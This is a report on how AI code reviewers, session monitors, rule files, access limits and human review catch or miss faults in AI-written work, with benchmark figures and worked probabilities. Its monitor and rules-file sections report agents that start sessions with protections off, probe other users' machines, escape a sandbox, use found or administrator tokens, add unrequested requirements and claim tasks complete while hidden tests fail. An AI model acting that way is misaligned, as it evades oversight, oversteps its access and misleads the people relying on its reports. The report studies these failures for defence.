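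### AI code reviewers

An AI reviewer is a language model instructed to look for faults in a code change. It can often also open other files and run tests. Because it doesn't depend on a list of patterns, it may find that a price calculation omits a factor or that the code never checks who owns an order, but it isn't guaranteed to check for either problem.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine code review systems on 174 real pull requests, each of which had introduced a bug that the project later fixed. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments counted as useful. A team that judged it only by its comments would overrate its ability to find bugs.

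The best systems found nearly half of the high-severity bugs, compared with about a quarter of the medium-severity ones. Having a model criticise and revise its own review raised its detection rate in every comparison, though for GPT-5.2 the gain was only three to six points, which could be chance.

These rates depend on three language models that judged whether a comment had identified the bug. On a sample of 60 comments, one of the models agreed with the majority of three developers 72% of the time. The researchers also used a language model to remove bugs that nobody could infer from the code change, so the detection rate for all bugs is probably below a third.

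A small model did slightly better on another set of naturally occurring defects, but many of its findings were doubtful. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 pull requests in which people had listed 136 problems. It found 56 of them (41%), but another 116 of its findings matched nothing on the list. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 22% of the listed problems.

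Newer models still let many wrong repairs through. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 repairs that agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed the benchmark's original tests, but stronger tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Each model worked at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much it does before it answers:

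| Model | Effort | Wrong repairs accepted | Correct repairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 60% | 9% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% |

Opus caught one more wrong repair at high effort than at medium, and the cost of a review rose from about 9 cents to 12. At low effort, some reviews were cursory, and every review in which the model skipped its written reasoning ended in approval.

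Even a reviewer that misses half the faults has some value. If one in six incoming repairs is wrong, 83.3% would be correct without review, compared with 90.9% of the repairs that Opus would accept at medium effort.

The table may understate how well the reviewers did. For 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, an AI coder judged that the bug report didn't require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so some of the approvals may have been reasonable. Without those 32, the study would not establish that high effort beats low effort for any of the models. Opus seemed to have memorized many of the official fixes. Given only the bug report, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the report didn't contain, so its results on private code could differ.

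Shen and Zhang work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has an AI reviewer check every upload of code. Their finding that no setting is a strong gate does not help promote that tool.

Automated reviewers can also reject correct work. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed code that describes electronic circuits. They missed only 28 of 504 bugs (5.6%) that occurred naturally in code written by language models, but they rejected about 22% of the correct designs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often judge correct code to be wrong and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

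The hardware study also compared natural bugs with bugs the researchers had inserted in the same designs. The models missed 28 natural bugs and only nine of the 504 inserted ones. An inserted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a natural one sits in model-generated code that looks right, so tests with inserted bugs tend to overstate what a reviewer catches. Kumar and colleagues report a far larger gap, but its size is doubtful because they located their real bugs automatically from the lines each fix had changed.

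A second AI reviewer may add less than people expect. If two reviewers each miss 47% of faults and their mistakes are independent, both miss

0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 22%

If they have the same blind spots, both still miss 47%. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can replace human inspection, concedes that a model may overlook the weaknesses that models in its own family tend to write. It also warns that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewer in the code.

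Agreement among AI agents isn't reliable just because there are many of them. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty. Its check catches 80% of the faults and flags 10% of the sound changes:

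| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The share of alerts that are right is

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

even though the check catches four faults out of five. It is useful, because a change that passes has only a 1.2% chance of being faulty (10 out of 865), compared with 5% before the check. But the people who handle the alerts mostly see it being wrong. If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, they spend more than 22 hours on the 135 alerts, and nearly 16 of those hours go to sound changes. They may then start to skim. If they wrongly dismiss one true alert in four, the team fixes 30 faults instead of 40, although the check works exactly as before.

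Alerts are more often right when faults are common. If 200 of the 1,000 changes were faulty, two-thirds of the same check's alerts would be right (160 out of 240). A tool's alerts are therefore right more often on a test set full of flaws than they would be in ordinary work. CodeQL's alerts were right 67% of the time when 39% of the programs were flawed. If only 5% had been flawed, they would have been right about 14% of the time, assuming the same detection and false-alarm rates. Opus 5.5 at medium effort would be right in about a third of its alerts and would miss 24 of the 50 faults.

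Developers dismiss many automated alerts. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit's AI reviewer that developers had replied to by September 2025. Developers rejected 56.3% of these comments, accepted 36.4% and discussed the rest. Some rejected comments were out of scope or conflicted with the team's habits, so a rejection doesn't always mean a false alarm. More than 90% of the reviewer's comments got no reply, and the study can't show whether developers fixed those problems or ignored them. The share of comments that developers accepted rose over time.

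*QASecClaw* (2026) warns that real vulnerabilities can go unnoticed among false alerts and reach live systems. It proposes that a language model filter the alerts before people read them. This would save time, but reviewers would miss any real vulnerability whose alert the filter discarded.

According to *Refute-or-Promote*, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently closed its reward scheme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of reports that were confirmed below 5%.

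### Monitors that follow a whole session

Most controls on agents judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. In July 2026, OpenAI explained that this isn't enough for models that work for hours or days, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. For example, an agent at the online shop might copy customer records to a temporary folder for a test. An hour later it compresses the folder to save space, then uploads the archive so that a colleague can read an error log. Only someone who follows all three steps can tell that customer data is leaving the shop's systems.

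Capable models have also sometimes worked around individual checks.

OpenAI's monitor checks the session as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. FaithDetector uses a similar record to check whether a report is true, but only after the report is finished, which is too late to stop an action. OpenAI had also found that its models retained instructions less well in long sessions, so it trained this one to retain them.

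To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gave three examples:

- The model started another agent session with protections switched off, although the job didn't require this.
- It explored other running machines that belonged to its user, and tried without success to enter some that belonged to other employees.
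- It issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out.

The last action did no harm only because it failed, so "low severity" describes its outcome better than its risk.

OpenAI published no detection rate or false-alarm rate. A replay of known failures can't show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but the finding depends partly on the monitor's ability to detect circumvention.

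### A rules file compared with a gate

Many teams rely on a page of written instructions in the repository to control the agents that read it. Dhuri's test compared such a file with a gate, a program without AI that sits between the agent and a service and blocks every request on a fixed list.

The 278-word rules file told agents, for example, to keep passwords out of the code and to do exactly what each task asked. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model worked on small web applications with the rules file, with no file, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri scored the results with hidden tests.

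The rules file lowered Codex CLI's pass rate on the hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. One rule required a unique key for any operation that a customer's software might retry, such as a payment, so that repeating the request wouldn't charge the customer twice. Codex CLI added this requirement to operations where the task hadn't asked for it, but the hidden tests sent requests without a key.

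In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. It correctly reported that its own tests passed. Dhuri accepts that Codex CLI's reading of the rule was defensible, because the file also required agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous.

All the agents except Gemini CLI were also tested in situations where they might cross a boundary: a service refused their request while a forbidden route was open, a destructive shortcut was available, or the project text included an instruction to send away an access token. With the gate in place, the agents tried to cross the boundary in 5 of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked every request. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of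 45 runs, though the service itself refused them in three of those runs.

Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the agents with the rules file and those with no file faced these three temptations only behind the gate, so the study can't show whether the rules file would have restrained an agent without the gate. One test offers a hint that it might. OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs without the file, and no such token reached the service in the runs with the file. But in one run with the file, the agent tried an administrator's token on a destructive request, and the gate stopped it.

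Dhuri worked alone, ran each combination once, and switched off the agents' permission prompts that might have stopped some of the attempts. The gate's perfect record is also limited evidence, because Dhuri had designed every boundary and could list each one, and a gate can't block a harmful request that nobody thought to forbid. Still, its list applied equally to every agent, while the effect of the rules file depended on how each agent interpreted it.

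### Limited access and recovery

Limiting an agent's access reduces harm even when nobody notices a fault, whereas detection helps only if a check catches the fault and somebody acts on it. If the agent repairing the shop's discount has a database password that lets it read prices but not delete orders, a mistaken deletion fails. If the agent works on a separate test database, as Replit arranged after its agent deleted live data, a mistaken deletion destroys only a copy. A key that expires after an hour won't work for a stranger who finds it the next day.

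Dhuri's experiment accidentally gave its agents more access than they needed. Every agent could read keys for four AI companies, though none needed more than one. In one run an agent printed all four, but no agent used another company's key. Removing the extra keys would have eliminated the risk without any monitoring.

Limiting an agent's access can reduce losses more than checking its changes. Suppose each of the 50 faulty changes would cause $10,000 of damage. The check that catches 80% of them lets ten through, for a loss of $100,000. If the team instead has no check but limits the agent's access so that each fault costs at most $1,000, it loses $50,000. With both, it loses $10,000. Limits don't help with every fault, though, since an agent allowed to change prices can still set a wrong one.

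Backups help recover lost data, provided that the agent can't delete them too and somebody has tested restoring them. They can't undo a disclosure, and they don't help if an error goes unnoticed for longer than the backups are kept. If a shop keeps daily backups for 30 days and discovers after six months that an agent corrupted its order records, every remaining backup contains the corrupted records.

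## What human reviewers catch and miss

People noticed nearly all of the best-documented failures, but seldom during a planned review. The main cases came to light like this:

| Failure | Who or what noticed first | Time to discovery | What had passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized cloud database | The developer, from a bill | Six months | Tests and scanners |
| Deleted Replit database | The user, at his next session | Not known | A code freeze that nothing enforced |
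| False claim about database tables | The user, by restarting the server | Not known | The agent's own assessment |
| Infinite loop at sketch.dev | The engineers, from an outage | Not known | Human review |
| Moonwell's wrong price | The risk manager | Four minutes | An AI reviewer, human reviewers, a test and a vote |
| Wiping instructions in Amazon Q | Security researchers | Six days | Amazon's release process |
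| Passwords sent to an AI service | A monitoring product | Up to three weeks | Nothing had checked what the assistant read |
| Screenshots in public repositories | Glow Labs | Perhaps two months at one company | Text scanners, and colleagues who viewed the images |
| OpenAI model's public pull request | OpenAI, while monitoring a trial | Not stated | A sandbox that the model escaped |
| Invented cases in *LNU v. Blanche* | The judges | Not known | The lawyers who filed the briefs |
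| Invented quotations in *Fletcher v. Experian* | The judges | Possibly over three months | The lawyer who filed the brief |
| False references in Deloitte's report | An academic reader | About a month | Deloitte and the government department |
| Nonexistent books in the Chicago Sun-Times | Readers | Two days | The newspaper's editors hadn't reviewed the list |
| False diabetes diagnosis | An employee of the medical practice | Not known | The same employee, who saved the wrong version |

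The last case is the only one in which somebody apparently caught the error while checking the work before using it, and even then the false summary went into the record. But the table makes planned review look worse than it is, because when a colleague catches a fault before release, it usually gets only a comment on a pull request, and nobody outside the team hears about it.

Users mostly found failures by encountering the damage. This works only when the damage is visible, and it happens too late to prevent that damage. Outside researchers and readers found problems that had not yet caused visible harm, but they can examine only what is public. In the two court cases, the judges found the errors before the opponents did. Moonwell's risk manager was the fastest because it was watching live prices, but even four minutes was too slow to prevent a large loss.

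### What people know that automated checks don't

*Three AIs Missed It. One Human Didn't* (Lovelace, 2026) describes a planned review that worked. Lovelace, a developer with little experience of server code, used Claude Code for the parts he couldn't write. He reviewed the result himself, ran the tests, and had two more AI tools, Cursor and CodeRabbit, review it. They found a few problems, which he fixed. A colleague then asked him to open the application in two windows, change profiles in one, and try to save an update in the other. When he did, the profiles fell out of sync.

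The colleague knew from experience how such systems fail and could therefore suggest a test that nobody had written. This is one anecdote, and Lovelace published it because the colleague outperformed three AI tools, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

A small experiment suggests that AI reviewers are more likely to lack the knowledge to catch a bug when it breaks an obscure convention. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in five Python functions, each wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One function should have called for aircraft maintenance when a plane reached its limit of either flying hours or flights, but the code required both. A plane that makes many short hops would therefore stay in service after reaching its limit of flights. An aircraft mechanic would know the rule, but a programmer might not. AI review caught between 0% and 100% of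 these bugs, depending on how obscure the convention was and which model did the review.

People may also know things about the work that nobody has written down. The owner of the online shop knows that customers shouldn't combine two discount codes, even if the request to the agent didn't mention it. An employee who sees a client's name in a screenshot knows that the client expects privacy.

Developers say they now spend more of their reviews on matters such as design and intent. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted in this way, and 14% disagreed. Some said AI had freed them to do this by clearing away minor faults.

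Reviewers who know how a product should behave can still fail to think of the right case in time. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging the fix.

### Twice as many pull requests

Reviewers also need time, and AI assistants can produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had 196,212 pull requests and records of who used AI tools and when.

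The company reached its goal after ten months. Each active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's total grew 3.1 times because it also had more developers, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
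|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Suppose the company used to have 100 pull requests in a given period and now has 310. The number that no person reviewed would have risen from 11 to about 99, and the number that people commented on would have risen from 39 to about 65. Reviewers were therefore doing more work, but about nine times as many pull requests went unreviewed by any colleague.

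Reviewers didn't approve AI-written code more readily than other code. After the goal was set, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Human review declined across the whole company, which had begun to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

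A similar decline appears in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers pull requests in 2,135 open-source repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand changed lines on work with detectable AI use as they had on all work in early 2024, and 46% as many on work without detectable AI use.

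The share of pull requests with a formal review hardly changed, staying around 80% for work without detectable AI use. A manager who tracked only that share would have seen no problem. Fewer comments don't prove that people read less carefully, because AI reviewers may have already raised the minor points, and a large change may contain many lines that need no comment.

### What a flat revert rate can show

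Despite the thinner review at the company that He and colleagues studied, the usual signs of trouble didn't increase. The share of pull requests that were merged stayed fairly flat, falling from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly.

This is evidence in favour of the new arrangement, because reverts would have risen if automated review had let through many changes that broke the product within hours. The researchers also found that, within 7 or 14 days of an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

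But a revert happens only if somebody notices the fault and decides to undo the whole change. Roughly,

revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × chance that a fault leads to a revert

The revert rate can stay the same even when the share of faulty changes doubles. It is 2% if 4% of changes are faulty and half of those are reverted, and still 2% if 8% are faulty and a quarter of those are reverted. This could happen if people look at less of the code and so notice fewer of its faults.

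Engineers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Some faults take longer to appear than any of these measures allow. Intel's undefined constant lasted more than three weeks, and the oversized cloud database lasted six months. An exposed password may not lead to a revert, because undoing the change doesn't make the password secret again.

A flat failure rate can also hide an increase in the number of failures customers experience. If 2% of changes are faulty, 100 changes contain two faults and 310 contain about six.

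He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out some decline. To find out whether thinner review let more defects through, someone would have to take random samples of merged changes from before and after and examine both equally closely.

### Why reviewers approve what they haven't checked

AI-written code is often tidy, well named and accompanied by passing tests, which used to be signs that a colleague had taken care. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he once reviewed a colleague's code less rigorously if that person usually wrote working code, but now had to examine every change as if an intern had written it. A colleague's reputation is little help in judging code the colleague may not have read.

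In the survey, 40% of respondents said they saw subtly incorrect code more often than before AI assistants, compared with 26% who saw it less often. Subtle errors are harder to find in large changes, and 60% saw oversized changes more often, compared with 13% who saw them less often. Nearly half (47%) said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to. These are the memories and opinions of people at one company, and only 9% of those invited took part, so the figures can't establish how much worse reviews became.

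An author who hasn't read the code can't help the reviewer. Forty-nine per cent of respondents said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain a change, and 26% said less common. Some authors passed the reviewer's questions to their agent and returned its answers.

Reviewers then have to depend more on the agent's own description. In the survey, 47% of developers said missing context in pull request descriptions had become less common, while 20% said it had become more common. This is an improvement if the descriptions are true, but more detail may only make a false description more convincing. More than a third of the work reports in the random sample had at least one false claim.

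*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. People who didn't own the code they were changing submitted 67.5% of them. Projects approved AI-assisted work from these contributors faster and with less scrutiny than AI-assisted work from core members. The reverse was true of work done without AI. One explanation is that contributors who don't own the code use AI for simpler changes.

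Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* quotes an anonymous senior engineer in Silicon Valley whose AI-written features crashed his company's product twice. His boss threatened to fire him if it happened again. The engineer said of the review that it was "easy to just blow it off", especially under pressure to work faster, because understanding code you didn't write is "famously hard". He went back to writing most of his code by hand. His story shows how a skilled person can end up skipping a review. Other programmers who replied to Newport, though, said their AI-written code had run for months without unusual trouble.

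Permission prompts create a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent asks a developer to approve 200 commands a week, and one in a thousand would do harm. A harmful command would come up about once every five weeks, in the same kind of prompt as the others. In between, reading each prompt carefully would take time and bring no visible benefit. Claude Code's option to stop asking about a command removes some of the tedium, but also the developer's chance to notice when that command would be dangerous.

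The silent approvals at the company whose output doubled may reflect the same habit, but approving a three-line change without comment can also be sensible. He and his colleagues counted written comments, so they couldn't tell a careful reader who left no comment from someone who approved the change without reading it.

### Experiments with human reviewers

Few experiments measure how many faults people find in AI-written work. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for studies that compare review by people alone, by AI alone and by both. Most existing experiments test whether AI helps people review, and the help has been limited.

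*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews changed what expert developers paid attention to. With the reviews, the developers found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident. A developer who follows up the AI's comments has less time to check the code the AI didn't comment on.

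Checking AI output also takes time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which an AI suggested a fix whenever a reviewer commented on code. From 17 October to 21 November 2024, reviewers who saw these fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at the changes than those who didn't. They felt responsible for checking the AI's fix as well as the author's code. When the tool showed the fixes to authors but collapsed them for reviewers, the increase disappeared.

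People can also lose the skills they need to review work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, without working much faster on average. The experiments tested learners, so they don't show that experienced reviewers decline in the same way.

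Human review was much more effective in a study of medical notes drafted by speech recognition software. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed the notes. These are presumably the shares of notes with at least one such error. In a separate simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing, so a busy one might be tempted to skim.

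The clinicians had an advantage over most code reviewers because they had usually been at the appointment and could compare the draft with their memory of it. But the review warns that omissions are particularly hard to find, since the reader has to notice that something is absent. If a draft leaves out an allergy, for example, the remaining text can still read normally.

Careful human readers can also find fault with AI-written code that has passed every automated test. Nolan reports a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a prominent industry test. Reviewers can reject code for reasons other than bugs, such as poor structure, so the figure doesn't measure how many hidden defects they found.

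### People and AI on the same bugs

The best direct comparison of human and AI reviewers uses bugs that people eventually found. Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests that each introduced a known bug, drawn from the histories of 98 open-source projects. The original human reviewers caught the bug before the merge in 500 of them and missed it in the other 500, where someone fixed it later. The researchers gave AI agents the same pull requests without telling them that there was a bug, and counted a catch if the bug was among an agent's five most important comments.

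The best agent used Claude Opus 5. The last column shows the bugs that either the original reviewers or the agent caught:

| Bugs | Original reviewers | Claude Opus 5 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 found before the merge | 100% | 79.6% | 100% |
| 500 found after the merge | 0% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| All 1,000 | 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |

The agent caught nearly two-thirds of the bugs that had got past people, and each review took 9.8 minutes and cost $2.97 on average. It also caught more of the severe bugs than the human record would lead one to expect, while people were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, caught 47.7% of the bugs, and Opus 5 caught 71.9% five months later.

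The agent's 71.9% can't be compared directly with the human 50%, because the researchers fixed the human score by choosing equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. If they had chosen 700 caught and 300 missed, people would have scored 70%. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found, and it doesn't measure how often the agent's other comments were wrong.

The agents' detection rates fell by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from two large private repositories at one company. In the public projects, a reviewer could see 46.1% of the bugs from the changed lines alone. In the private ones, the share was 22.8%, and finding the rest required knowing the project, reading other files or running the program. This difference explained about a fifth of the fall. The agents may also have seen some of the public code in training.

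The 71.9% rate is about twice the best rate in CR-Bench-v2. The two benchmarks used different bugs, models and rules for counting a catch, so neither gives a general detection rate. Many bugs went undetected in both.

AI reviewers can also check material that human reviewers usually don't, such as code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several noted that the AI had opened the authors' code and found errors there. One wrote that a human reviewer wouldn't have done this, and that if the AI had read the code correctly, the paper's core data were wrong. Reviewers of scientific papers are usually unpaid and busy, so an AI that reads all the code could find errors that even expert reviewers miss because they don't read it.

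The maintainers of the program curl closed their reward scheme for security reports because too few were correct, but they have also benefited from AI. In a February 2026 talk cited in *Vibe Coding* (2026), curl's lead developer, Stenberg, said the project had fixed more than a hundred issues found by AI analysis tools. He added that the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

Developers heavily filter the code changes that AI agents suggest in review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the changes suggested by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by human reviewers. Some of the rejected AI suggestions may have been correct.

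People may be most useful when an AI reviewer has found a defect and failed to act on it. In some of the reviews that Shen and colleagues collected, the model named the defect in its comments and still approved the repair. Anyone who read the comments could have stopped the repair, but a program that acts only on the verdict would have let it through.

### The value of a second check

Suppose one check misses 20% of faults and another misses 30%. If a miss by one says nothing about whether the other will miss too, then both miss

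0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

Real checks tend to overlook some of the same faults. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and rises as the checks increasingly miss the same faults. Then

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives

0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.06 + 0.09 = 15%

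Out of 100 faults, the first check misses 20. The second check catches 14 of those if its misses are unrelated to the first's, but only about five if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, even though its overall miss rate is the same in both cases. A team choosing a second check should therefore consider how it differs from the first, as well as how good it is.

The CRBugBench results allow a rough estimate of ρ for people and AI. The original reviewers missed 50% of the bugs, Claude Opus 5 missed 28.1%, and both missed 17.9%. Unrelated misses would have given about 14%, so

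ρ = (0.179 − 0.1405) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.281 × 0.719) ≈ 0.17

That is a low correlation, and it supports using AI alongside people. But the 82.1% they caught between them combines two separate reviews. Most of the original reviewers presumably never saw an AI's comments. If they had, the AI might have drawn their attention away from bugs they would otherwise have caught, as it seems to have done in the experiment with expert developers. To keep the two checks separate, a person could review the change before reading the AI's comments.

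A reviewer who reads only the assistant's work report is in a much worse position. Suppose the assistant overlooks 20% of the faults in its work. Its report won't mention them, so a reviewer with no other source of information will miss them too, however carefully they read. If the reviewer misses 30% of all faults, that 30% includes the assistant's entire 20%, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.76, the highest these two rates allow. Even for faults the assistant did notice, the report may leave out details a reader would need.

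The same dependence can affect an AI reviewer that sees a pull request's description. In CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes missed bugs because they trusted a misleading description or code comment. The agents also rarely ran the program, and even Claude Opus 5 executed code in only 9.7% of its steps.

Moonwell shows that several checks can together give little protection. If an AI reviewer, the human reviewers, the test and the voters had each missed 30% of faults independently, only 0.8% of faults would have got past all four (0.3⁴). We can't tell from one failure whether their misses were correlated, but they may have been, because the code looked reasonable, the test accepted any positive price, and most voters probably assumed that somebody else had examined the numbers. There was no test for whether the price was plausible, which would have been a different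 kind of check.

For a code change, a reviewer can get independent evidence by running the program, opening the session log, or trying a case that the author didn't mention, as Lovelace's colleague did. Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI developers go further and have independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, who would have to explain it without AI help. A failed audit would halt any release that depends on the work. Nobody has yet shown that such audits find more defects, but they would at least show whether any person understands what the assistant made.

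A check by a second AI is less independent, because related models can miss the same errors. One scientist who assessed reviews of Nature papers reported using Claude Code to confirm a finding, although a Claude model was among the AI reviewers being assessed.
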